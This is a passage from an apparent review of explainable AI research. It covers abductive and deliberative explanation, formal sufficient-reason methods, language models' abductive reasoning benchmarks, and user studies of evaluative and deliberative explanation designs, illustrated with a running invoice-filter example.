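Researchers disagree about who should propose and test the hypotheses. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) assign much of this work to the user. They combine Peirce's scattered remarks into five steps: noticing something surprising, generating possible explanations, judging how plausible they are, settling on one, and testing it against further cases while being ready to drop it. This process takes time and depends on what the person already knows. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that no sentence or image is an explanation by itself, because explaining is an activity. They see limited value in systems that "spoon feed" explanations to users, and want tools that let people discover when a system works well or badly and share what they find.

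For the filter, this could be a page where the recipient changes parts of a message and watches the score. The proposal fits what psychologists know about how experts make sense of complex events, but Hoffman and colleagues did not test such a tool. Many people won't explore. In experiments by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Those who do investigate may already be suspicious. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence tended to report relying less on the AI system. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Exploration therefore seems better suited to developers and auditors than to someone with half a minute to deal with an invoice.

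Medianovskyi and Pietarinen want to move more of the reasoning into the system. They argue that current methods produce only raw material for an explanation. A list of importance scores leaves the user to guess why those features mattered. The scores may also vary by method. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) compared five explanation methods on the same models and students and found systematic disagreement. Counterfactual examples, which show a small change that would reverse a decision, can describe a change the user can't make. For example, a lender's system might show an applicant that someone of the same age with a higher degree would have got the loan. This may be true of the model, but the applicant would be years older by the time they earned the degree.

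At present the user has to recognise that such an answer is useless. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen think a system could do this itself if it could perform genuine abduction, by which they mean inventing new hypotheses as well as filtering a given list. They don't supply a method, and they concede that the final choice still depends on the user's expertise. *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) found that neither theories of abduction nor the systems it reviewed dealt adequately with creative hypotheses.

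Language models make part of this demand easier to meet because they can write any number of hypotheses on request. But they may choose the ones people find convincing. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that these models recognise patterns that match people's preferences among explanations. A language model asked about the invoice might well give the new address as the cause without access to the filter's values, so someone would still have to check that hypothesis against the filter.

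For this reason, whether a hypothesis is tested seems to matter more than who proposes it. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes two ways to divide the work. The user can propose a hypothesis and the AI system can look for evidence for and against it, or the system can propose one and the user can judge it from experience or run tests. For example, the recipient might ask, "Is it because of the new address?" and the filter could test this by rerunning the message with the old address.

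### How 14 clinicians looked for alternatives

In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (2019), Wang, Yang and colleagues choose explanations to fit the way people reason. For instance, they link examples to reasoning by similarity and rules to deduction. They also propose explanations that counteract common errors in diagnosis.

| Common error | What the system could show |
|---|---|
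| Judging by resemblance to one familiar condition | Typical patients for each diagnosis, and how this patient differs |
| Overestimating how common a memorable diagnosis is | How often each diagnosis occurs |
| Fixing on the first idea | Which findings point to other diagnoses, and what would change the prediction |
| Looking only for confirming evidence | The patient's findings first and the predicted diagnosis afterwards |

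The last suggestion reverses the usual design, in which the system shows its answer first and the details on request.

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a diagnostic tool for intensive care. Its model predicted diagnoses from 17 vital signs and similar measurements recorded during a patient's first 24 hours. Fourteen hospital doctors, with an average of 2.9 years' experience, each used it to diagnose one or two real cases while thinking aloud.

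Most of the doctors deliberately ignored the model's prediction until they had formed their own hypothesis, then used the prediction to look for alternatives. If the predicted risk of a disease was higher than they expected, they looked for the measurements that might be responsible. Some assumed that their first diagnosis was wrong and searched for another that would fit. One doctor said that a counterfactual rule helped to rank the possibilities, even though nobody can change a patient's history. After seeing that the model was right about the first patient, another doctor began with its prediction for the second and reached the wrong conclusion.

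The doctors also exposed weaknesses in the explanations. One found it contradictory that the two blood pressure readings pushed the prediction of a heart attack in opposite directions. Several wanted to see similar past patients but did not trust the tool's similarity score and preferred to compare the measurements themselves. They also asked for notes and heart traces that the model had never used, which could help them diagnose the patient but not explain the prediction.

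The study describes in detail how doctors use internal measures to generate and reject hypotheses. It doesn't show that the tool made their diagnoses more accurate, because Wang and colleagues did not measure accuracy or include a comparison group. They also sometimes prompted the doctors to consider particular features.

### An experiment with three styles of explanation

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, compared explanations based on Peirce's three kinds of inference. In one study, 659 people identified a handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people decided whether a review was good, average or bad. Each person judged a single item and saw the model's answer, either alone or with one of these explanations:

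- **Inductive.** Three similar examples from the class the model had chosen. The user has to work out the rule they share.
- **Abductive.** A heatmap on the digit, or highlighted words in the review. The user has to decide which part was the cause.
- **Deductive.** A written rationale for the digit, or a chart of the words for and against each rating. The user only has to decide whether to believe it.

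By design, the model was wrong on half the items, and its own uncertainty was low on half and high on half.

When Cau and colleagues asked what had helped most, people in both studies ranked the digit or review itself first. For reviews, the explanation came second and the model's answer third. For digits, the explanation came second when the model was wrong, and the model's answer came second when it was right.

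Examples had the clearest effect, and it was harmful. With digits, they nearly quadrupled the odds that people would agree with the model, whether or not the model was certain. When the model was certain but wrong, examples cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of the odds without any explanation. With reviews, examples significantly increased agreement only when the model was uncertain, and no explanation style significantly changed accuracy. Cau and colleagues describe the persuasive effect as consistent across both tasks, which slightly overstates these results.

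The likely reason is that all the examples came from the class the model had chosen. If the model misclassifies a 1 as a 7 and shows three similar 7s, the user sees evidence for only one hypothesis. Showing the most similar 1s as well would let the user compare the two hypotheses.

In both tasks, people who saw the abductive style's highlights agreed with the model less often when it was certain, and more often when it was uncertain, than people who saw no explanation. This did little harm here because the certain predictions were wrong as often as the uncertain ones. In ordinary use, certain predictions should be right more often, so the same behaviour would lead to more mistakes. People also recognised only about 22% of the uncertain predictions as uncertain.

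Deductive explanations lowered accuracy on digits when the model was certain, but their other effects were mixed. They may have been at a disadvantage with digits because they used words while the other explanations used pictures.

Other studies have found mixed results for examples. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found that explanations with examples increased reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. But in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with inductive explanations, which use examples, and 48% with deductive ones. Yet they trusted the AI more when it gave deductive explanations. That study only compared the two styles with each other, on a nutrition task, so the effect of examples may depend on the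 task and on which examples people see.

The experiment shows what happens when people have to find the cause themselves with little help. It is not a fair test of abduction as Peirce understood it, because a heatmap offers no rival hypotheses and no way to test them. Cau, Spano and Tintarev had already noticed that researchers often use this style of explanation in user studies without intending to (*Considerations for Applying Logical Reasoning to Explain Neural Network Outputs*, 2020).

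### The attraction of a single cause

Even people who consider several hypotheses may stop too early. Hoffman and colleagues quote the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who includes simplicity among the preferences that guide people's explanations. Suppose the recipient reads that the filter did not recognise the sender. That seems enough to explain the flag, so the recipient adds the new address to the list of known senders and runs the filter again. The flag remains because the filter had also registered time pressure, and the new score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

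A preference for simple explanations is often reasonable. If 2% of the supplier's invoices come from a new address, 10% involve time pressure, and the two are independent, only 0.2% have both. But they may not be independent, because impostors often use both. If half the invoices from new addresses also involved time pressure, the two causes together would be as common as a new address alone.

The explanation can still be short if the developers search thoroughly for causes first. In this case, they would need to read only one more value before telling the recipient, "The address is new and the message uses urgent language. Approving the address will not be enough."

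### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a more general objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989. People can compare only the hypotheses they have thought of, and these may all be false, which would make the winner merely the best of a bad lot. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, point out that the objection holds even if the best of all possible explanations is usually true, since people may not have thought of it.

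The invoice could easily produce a bad lot. Suppose an overnight update changed the weight for known senders from −3 to −1. The filter recognised the supplier and detected no time pressure or unnamed pattern. The score was 2 − 1 = 1, and the confidence was 73%. The second of the three hypotheses also predicted 73%, so someone who looked only at the confidence would blame the payment terms.

Lipton replied that we can always compare a hypothesis with its own negation, and one of the two must be true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers that a negation usually explains nothing. "The filter did not respond to the payment terms" gives no reason for a flag, so we would choose the payment terms as the explanation even though they had no effect. Lipton also argued that anyone who can rank explanations reliably must tend to have the true one on the list. Dellsén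 rejects this too, and it is hard to believe of someone trying to explain why a single email was flagged. Jonah Schupbach argued instead that a form of inference is not to blame for the hypotheses people apply it to. Even if he is right, that doesn't help someone who has received a false explanation.

Other replies change the rule. A hypothesis might have to meet a minimum standard as well as beat its rivals. In the example, the concept values would show that none of the three hypotheses meets this standard, because none predicts a known sender, no time pressure and no remainder. *There Are No Bad Lots* (Davey, 2024) allows the inference only when people have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so the inference comes late in an inquiry. Dellsén suggests that a conception of abduction closer to Peirce's avoids the objection altogether. On that conception, the conclusion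 is only that there is reason to suspect the payment terms, which can be true even if the real cause is the update. But the recipient still has to decide what to do about the invoice.

For some models, developers can list every possible explanation. If the filter has no remainder and its weights are fixed and known, only three combinations of concepts can make it flag a message with an attachment request: a stranger without time pressure, a stranger with time pressure, and a known sender with time pressure. The filter must have registered one of them. Developers have no such short list for an ordinary network, so a careful explanation of its output would mention which causes they had tested: "We tried changing the address, the payment terms and the layout. Only changing the address removed the flag."

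## How can a system compute abductive explanations?

For a filter with three known weights, anyone can list the possible explanations of a flag by hand. A program can do this for larger systems once somebody has defined in logic what counts as an explanation. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, give the usual definition. It needs a theory T, an observation O and a set of permitted assumptions. A set E of those assumptions explains O if

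T ∪ E ⊨ O, and T ∪ E is consistent.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so O must be true whenever T and E are true. For the email filter, T is the formula plus the rule that nobody is both a known and an unknown sender, and O is the flag. The set {attachment request, unknown sender} explains the flag because a message with both features scores at least 2. The attachment request alone does not explain it, because a known sender could bring the score down to −1. Without the consistency condition, {known sender, unknown sender} would also count as an explanation, since a contradiction entails everything.

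Someone has to choose which assumptions the program may make, and *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* notes that developers normally specify the level of the theory at which explanations are expressed. If they permit assumptions about single words, the program will give the word "attached" as the reason for the flag, and the recipient will have to work out what that means.

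Tudor and colleagues use s(CASP), a logic programming system that works backwards from the observation. It can take each permitted assumption as true or false. It returns the assumptions it needed and the steps that led from them to the observation. This method suits rules that people can read, but explaining a neural network requires T to describe the network itself.

### Which facts were enough?

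Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, did this by rewriting small networks as sets of constraints. The permitted assumptions are the facts of the input, which are already known. What the program has to find is a set of them that was enough for the output. If the model M gives the answer *k* for an input **v**, a set X of facts is a sufficient reason when

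every input that agrees with **v** on X also gets the answer *k*,

and no smaller set inside X has this property. Researchers call this an abductive explanation, although it is not a guess. Peirce's schema gives only a reason to suspect a hypothesis, whereas a sufficient reason comes with a proof.

Suppose a stranger's message urges a quick response and asks for an attachment, so it scores 4. To test a set of facts, we hold them fixed and set the other facts to the values that lower the score most.

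| Facts held fixed | Lowest possible score | Enough for a flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | −1 | no |
| Attachment request | −1 | no |
| Unknown sender | 0 | no |
| Time pressure, attachment request | 1 | yes |
| Time pressure, unknown sender | 2 | yes |
| Attachment request, unknown sender | 2 | yes |

Any two of the three facts are enough, but no single fact is. The message therefore has three sufficient reasons, each made up of two facts, and there is no logical basis for preferring one. A recipient who reads only "a stranger asked you to open an attachment" gets a true explanation but may wrongly conclude that the deadline made no difference.

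The guarantee also covers only the model's answer, not its confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends abductive explanations to cover confidence too. In the example, time pressure and the attachment request guarantee a flag, but if the sender were known, the confidence would be 73% instead of 98%. Either pair that includes the unknown sender guarantees at least 88% confidence. If a developer wanted an explanation to guarantee 85% confidence, only those two of the three pairs would still be sufficient reasons.

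To get the next message through, a sender needs the opposite kind of set, the smallest group of facts whose change could remove the flag. In this example, that is again any two of the three facts.

### Deleting facts one at a time

To find a sufficient reason, Ignatiev and colleagues start with all the facts and try deleting each in turn. After each deletion, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that agrees with the remaining facts but gets a different answer. They restore the deleted fact if the solver finds one and leave it out otherwise.

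For the stranger's message, we might try deleting the time pressure first. The other two facts still guarantee the flag, so we leave it out. Deleting either of the others now breaks the guarantee, so the result is {attachment request, unknown sender}. If we had started with the sender, the result would have been {time pressure, attachment request}, which is also a valid explanation, so the order of deletion determines which one we get.

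In an experiment on handwritten digits, the order in which the program tried to delete pixels changed the explanation. The network had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, in pictures of 784 pixels. When the program worked from the top left to the bottom right, the explanations kept the bottom of the picture. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that these explanations, though logically correct, give no reasonable hint of why the network chose the digit. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a different but equally valid explanation.

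The method needs one check per fact, and each check can be slow. For tables with 9 to 32 columns and networks with one small hidden layer, the average explanation took less than a second. For the digits, it took 53 seconds and kept about 64% of the pixels. Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest facts is much harder, and no such search on the digits finished within an hour.

Testing every fact separately and deleting all the ones that pass would save time, but it can delete too much. In the email example, any one of the three facts can be deleted, but no two can be deleted together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the winning answer's lead. If the lead is 1.0 and four pixels could reduce it by at most 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the program can safely delete the first three together, because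 their total is only 0.8.

On one network for recognising traffic signs, this method took 7 seconds to produce an explanation of 322 pixels, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for the best earlier method. It was faster on all four networks compared, though its explanations were slightly longer on one of them. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. For networks that are too large to check completely, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) loosens the definition of an explanation to allow for features the checker cannot decide about, and arranges the explanation as a hierarchy.

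These speeds depend on a weaker guarantee. In the traffic sign test, the deleted pixels could change by no more than 0.01, so the guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as a sticker on the sign. A driver would also learn little from a list of 322 pixels.

### Sufficient concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sufficient sets of concepts instead. They use CLIP to get a direction for each of 150 to 300 concepts, then erase concepts from an image's activation by reducing their strength to zero. A set of concepts is sufficient if keeping it preserves the model's answer, whichever other concepts are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, so a developer can see that the model may be relying on the surroundings.

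Nobody can test every combination of 200 concepts. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer, so one run with all other concepts erased is enough to test whether a set of concepts is sufficient. They report evidence that this holds for their image models, but the assumption is unsafe wherever a concept counts against the answer, and it would fail for the email filter. The colleague's message about the contract has all three concepts and scores 1. If we erase everything except time pressure, the score is 2 and the flag stays, so time pressure looks sufficient. But restoring "known sender" brings the score to −1 and removes the flag.

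Erasure also tests less than the logical definition requires, because it removes concepts that are present but never adds missing ones. For the stranger's message, time pressure would count as sufficient by itself, since erasure never tests the same message from a known sender.

The problem of choosing among explanations remains when they are made of concepts. One network had an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets of concepts per picture for lakes that it mistook for pasture. Canizales and colleagues count how many pictures share each set, and find that a few short sets cover most of the pictures. This is useful to a developer studying a recurring mistake, but less useful to somebody who wants an explanation for one picture.

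Even the shortest guaranteed explanation is sometimes too long. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that classify a picture by its resemblance to prototypes learned from parts of training pictures. Such a network usually explains its answer by showing the prototypes that matched best. In the paper's invented example, the network recognises a royal penguin "because of the beak", but it classifies another picture with an equally good match for the beak as an emperor penguin, because the second picture's other features match that species better.

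In their experiments, the ten best matches were usually too few to guarantee the answer. For a classifier of 200 bird species, guaranteeing the answer took an average of 217 prototypes when it was right and 352 when it was wrong. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people missed many of the concepts in a list of only 16. A complete explanation from such a network is therefore usually too long for people to read.

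### Ranking hypotheses by cost

When several sets of assumptions explain an observation, a system can give each assumption a cost and choose the set with the lowest total. Ignatiev and colleagues include costs in their definition but set them all to 1, so the best explanation is the one with the fewest assumptions.

Costs are more informative when the facts are unknown. Suppose the filter flags a supplier's invoice that asks the recipient to open an attachment, and the recipient can't see the concept values. As before, 2% of this supplier's invoices come from a new address and 10% involve time pressure. A natural choice of cost is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 3.9 for the new address and 2.3 for time pressure. Time pressure is therefore the explanation with the lowest cost, and both together cost 6.2. If criminals began to impersonate the supplier and the share of invoices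 from new addresses rose to 20%, the cost of that explanation would fall to 1.6, below that of time pressure.

Weighted abduction works in a similar way. The program generates hypotheses that explain the observation, and adjustable weights determine which it ranks as most plausible. Motoura, Hoshino and colleagues (2025), in *A Logical Formalisation of a Hypothesis in Weighted Abduction*, point out that weights chosen for an application will not suit every case, so the top hypothesis may not seem the most plausible to the user. They propose a dialogue to deal with this:

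1. The system presents one or more hypotheses.
2. The user marks some of their properties as positive, negative or neutral.
3. The system presents new hypotheses that have every property marked positive and none marked negative.
4. The two continue until there is nothing new to mark.

In one example, the observation is a high flow of water in a pipe. The system offers two partial explanations and the user marks both as positive. The system then presents the only hypothesis that contains both: someone opened the tap, which raised the flow in the tap, which raised the flow in the pipe.

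Motoura and colleagues prove that, under reasonable conditions, these dialogues always end. If the user has certain target hypotheses in mind and marks every property accordingly, the final hypotheses have all the properties that the targets share and none that the targets all lack. A simpler version of the dialogue guarantees this only when there is a single target.

The proof guarantees that users can reach the hypothesis they have in mind, even if it is false. A recipient who knows that the supplier has changed its billing service can usefully reject the hypothesis that the sender is an impostor. But if the same recipient rejects "the filter did not recognise the address" because the address looks right, the dialogue will move away from what may be the real cause. Marks on hypotheses about the filter should come from tests of the filter.

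### How well do language models do it?

Language models need no hand-written theory, and researchers have tested their abductive reasoning on many tasks. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on problems from 27 collections, covering areas such as medicine, detective stories and computer faults. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* ran a smaller comparison with mostly older models. Both treat generating a hypothesis and selecting one from a list as separate tasks.

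| Task | Whose score | Selecting | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened between two events (ART) | Average in *AbductionBench* | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| Explain a cause and its effect (e-CARE) | Average in *AbductionBench* | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| Include the right diagnosis in the top three (DDXPlus) | GPT-5.4 in *Wiring the 'Why'* | 98.7% | 63.0% |

Generating an explanation is harder than choosing one, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests. The original versions of ART and e-CARE offer two options, so guessing gets 50% right. In *AbductionBench*, another language model marked the generated explanations against a reference answer, and it may have rejected good explanations that differed from it.

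GPT-5.4 selected the right solution to long detective stories 43% of the time in the survey, below the human average of 47%. The best model in *AbductionBench* reached 73% on a sample of the same stories. The best human solvers exceed 80%.

Writing out the reasoning first helped models when the answer required a chain of steps. On one set of logic problems, it raised a small model's score from 13% to 68%. It often lowered scores when the task was to propose an open-ended hypothesis, in one case from 40% to 3% for another small model.

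The models did worst when evidence arrived gradually or they had to ask for it. In one task, they had to name the group behind a cyberattack and could revise their answer after each of four to six batches of evidence. In 78.5% of 400 runs, they never changed their answer. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one. In the tasks where models chose their own questions or tests, the share that were relevant fell as the investigation went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model overall, it fell from 52% to 25%, partly because the harder cases lasted longer.

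These results probably understate what current systems can do. Half of the eight models were small, none was among the strongest now available, and Salimi and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning in the tasks that presented evidence gradually. Still, a developer who wants a model to investigate flagged invoices should check whether it drops its first hypothesis when later evidence counts against it.

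### Explaining the world is not explaining oneself

In all these tasks, the evidence is in the text the model reads or in the answers to its questions. But the evidence for why a model produced a particular output is in that model's activations and weights. A language model that reads only the supplier's invoice would therefore explain the flag the same way before and after a change to the filter's weights.

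A model that explains its own output from the text alone is in the same position. Getting better at abduction would make its explanations more convincing, but it would make them more accurate only when the model decides for the reasons a sensible person would expect, which is when users least need an explanation. Tudor and colleagues warn that when someone asks a language model "why", the reply may be false or may justify a different answer. Salimi and colleagues likewise treat the models' written reasoning as output to study, not as a record of the internal computation.

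Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of changes to the models' own computations. The researchers then made those changes and scored the predictions against the results. No benchmark of detective stories or diagnoses includes such a test.

If a language model's suggested explanation of a flag is "an attachment request from an unknown sender", the developers can hold those two facts fixed and check whether changing anything else removes the flag. This takes one extra run if the system uses only three concepts, but nobody can try every possible message on a network that reads raw text, so a guarantee would need a proof from a solver.

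## How can deliberation structure an explanation?

Even with a proof that two facts were enough for a flag, the recipient still has to decide whether to pay the invoice. That takes deliberation, which means weighing reasons for and against several options before settling on one. Deliberation ends with a decision about what to do or accept, unlike abduction, which ends with a hypothesis about why something happened.

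Researchers use "deliberation" for several activities: slow and effortful thinking by the user, weighing evidence for each option, argument between the user and the system, and discussion among the people a system affects. A person can think hard about one option and never consider another, so a design that encourages effort may not help users weigh the evidence for each option.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

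Psychologists often contrast fast, intuitive thinking with slow, analytical thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely analyse each piece of AI advice. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the advice. Designs called cognitive forcing functions interrupt this habit. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in these fields make professionals pause before they commit to a decision.

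Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. In one design, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they chose first, then saw the suggestion and could revise their choice. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

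| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much better without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The figures work out to about 67% accuracy on those meals, compared with 72% when people saw everything at once. Forcing is therefore most attractive where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

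### Evidence for and against each option

Cognitive forcing gives people time to think, but any explanation they see still concerns only the machine's answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which normally makes no recommendation. Instead, the user picks a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it.

Miller gives the example of a tool that narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against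 it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better.

To compare pieces of evidence, a system needs a common scale. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Here are invented figures for the hypothesis that an invoice is fraudulent.

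| Fact | Share of fraudulent invoices | Share of genuine invoices | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address | 80% | 10% | +2.08 |
| Time pressure | 60% | 20% | +1.10 |
| Usual bank account | 10% | 90% | −2.20 |

If one invoice in ten is fraudulent, the new address and the time pressure together raise the probability of fraud from 10% to 73%. The usual bank account lowers it to 23%. Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent among fraudulent invoices and among legitimate ones. An explanation meant only to justify the warning would probably leave out the bank account. Le and colleagues also let the decision-maker discount irrelevant evidence, such as dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion.

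In a test of the method, 302 people judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. By design, the model was wrong about half of the houses. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better.

| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
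| Recommendation and the evidence behind it | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

People with evidence on all three prices scored significantly better than either of the other groups. But this result depends a good deal on the model's many mistakes. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, the advantage would disappear, because they would follow a wrong answer or reject a right one in about 30% of cases with the full evidence and 29% with a recommendation.

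*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a second, discouraging trial, in which 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. People who could open evidence for and against had an average Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.20 for people without help and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. None of these differences was significant. The model may not have been accurate enough to help much, since 44% of the unaided participants beat it. The evidence was also hidden behind buttons, and people who saw the same evidence without clicking scored 0.19.

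Miller had in mind experts making decisions that matter to them, which neither trial tested. The evidence in both trials also consisted of facts from a table. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) combines the weights with concepts found in images, so users can see evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

"Deliberative explanations", which Pei Wang and Nuno Vasconcelos proposed in 2019, show which parts of a picture are ambiguous to an image classifier. Each one marks a region and names two classes that the region could indicate. The method looks for regions that support both classes in a picture that is difficult to classify. In a photograph of a sparrow, the throat might support two species almost equally, while the wing clearly favours one. A birdwatcher would then know to look at the throat. The word "deliberative" slightly overstates what the network does, because it computes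 its scores in one pass and doesn't go back and forth between the species, but the user gets a specific region and two classes to deliberate about.

### Which arguments stand?

Weights of evidence add up, whereas an argument can defeat another argument outright. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Three arguments are enough to describe what the email filter does with the colleague's message about the contract:

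- A: Flag the message, because it asks for an attachment.
- B: Don't flag it, because the sender is known. (B attacks A.)
- C: A known sender is not enough, because the message also presses for time. (C attacks B.)

An argument stands if the arguments that stand defeat all of its attackers. To find them, a program starts with an empty set S and repeatedly replaces it with

F(S) = all arguments whose every attacker is attacked by a member of S.

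Nothing attacks C, so the first round gives {C}. C defeats B, which was the only attack on A, so the second round gives {A, C}. A third round adds nothing, so the flag stands. If the message set no deadline, there would be no C, and B would defeat A. The filter's formula gives the same results, with scores of 1 and −1. If two arguments attacked only each other, neither would stand under this rule, and a system could tell the user the question was open.

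The result is faithful here only because we took the attacks from the formula. Suppose the recipient adds argument D: "My colleague told me about this deadline yesterday, so it isn't suspicious." D attacks C, which restores B and defeats A. The filter would still flag the message, since it has no record of yesterday's conversation. D is a good reason to open the message, but it doesn't explain why the filter flagged it.

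Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, studied how people explain their judgements in conversation and found that they often give one premise and leave others unsaid. In "This is suspicious because it sets a deadline", the listener has to fill in the premise that deadlines make messages more suspicious. Berman developed a way to extract such arguments from generalised linear models, which include formulas like the filter's, so that the premise the reader fills in matches how the model produced its result. In the filter, a deadline always adds 2, so the missing premise is always true, but in a neural network a deadline might raise one message's score and lower another's, so the same premise could be false. Orthopaedic surgeons at a design workshop found Berman's explanations informative and could interpret them correctly.

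Berman also models explanation as a dialogue, including what a system should do when a question rests on a false assumption or has no available answer. If the recipient asks why it matters that the filter didn't recognise the colleague, the system should reply that the filter did recognise the colleague. The thesis opens with a tool at Sweden's public employment service that had no such dialogue. The tool listed ten factors behind each recommendation but didn't show how they had contributed, and a caseworker complained that they couldn't tell what had decided the recommendation.

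### Comparing views point by point

A person who disagrees with a recommendation usually disagrees with only part of the reasoning. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that finds that part. People judging applications to a graduate programme first stated how much each attribute, such as grades, should raise or lower the chance of admission. They then saw the AI's figures, discussed the differences with it through a chat interface, and could revise their own. The AI revised its figures too:

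new AI view = [(1 − U) × AI view + S × person's view] / (1 − U + S).

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5, a language model, rated the argument's strength on criteria such as clarity, evidence and logic. Suppose the AI's figure for an applicant's grades is +13 percentage points and the person's is −5. With U = 0.4 and S = 0.6, the AI's figure falls to +4. With a weaker argument (S = 0.2), it falls only to +8.5. If the AI is completely certain (U = 0), even a perfect argument (S = 1) moves its figure only halfway to the person's.

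Ma and colleagues tested this system with 153 people, comparing it with an ordinary explanation of the AI's recommendation and with no AI. They chose hard cases, on which the AI was right about half the time. People who deliberated were right 60% of the time and followed 47% of the AI's wrong suggestions. Those who saw the ordinary explanation were right 52% of the time and followed 65% of the wrong suggestions. Both groups had made their own prediction first, so forced reflection alone can't explain the difference.

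However, people who deliberated didn't do significantly better than people without AI. They moved only a median of 9% of the way towards the AI's prediction, compared with 54% in the other group. Ignoring an AI that is right half the time is sensible, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would listen to a better one. The discussions did expose a bias in the model, which gave American applicants 11 points for their country and took 4 from Asian applicants. Of the 48 people who deliberated, 15 noticed it.

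Updating the figures makes the explanation less faithful to the model. Once the figure for grades has moved from +13 to +4, it describes a compromise, while the underlying admissions model still gives grades the same weight as before. Thirteen participants were unsure why or how the AI's assessment had changed. Showing the model's original figure next to the negotiated one could avoid this confusion.

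### Discussion among the people affected

People whom a system scores may care less about a single decision than about whether anyone should use the system at all. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) put that question to 43 people without technical training, 31 in eight groups and 12 alone. The system was an algorithm for predicting Austrian job-seekers' chances of employment. The public employment agency shelved it in 2021 without ever using it.

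Participants read a mock newspaper article and voted on whether the agency should use the algorithm. They then explored 36 cards, each answering a question about the system's data, workings, use or context. They also answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal. The groups had ten minutes to reach a joint decision, and at the end everyone voted again individually.

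People working alone answered about three of the four questions correctly on average, and people in groups about two. Those working alone often calculated the job-seeker's exact score, which no group did. But they missed hearing other views, and only 2 of the 12 changed their vote, compared with 11 of the 31 people in groups. The numbers are small and the groups had different backgrounds, so this is only a hint that discussion changes minds more than reading does.

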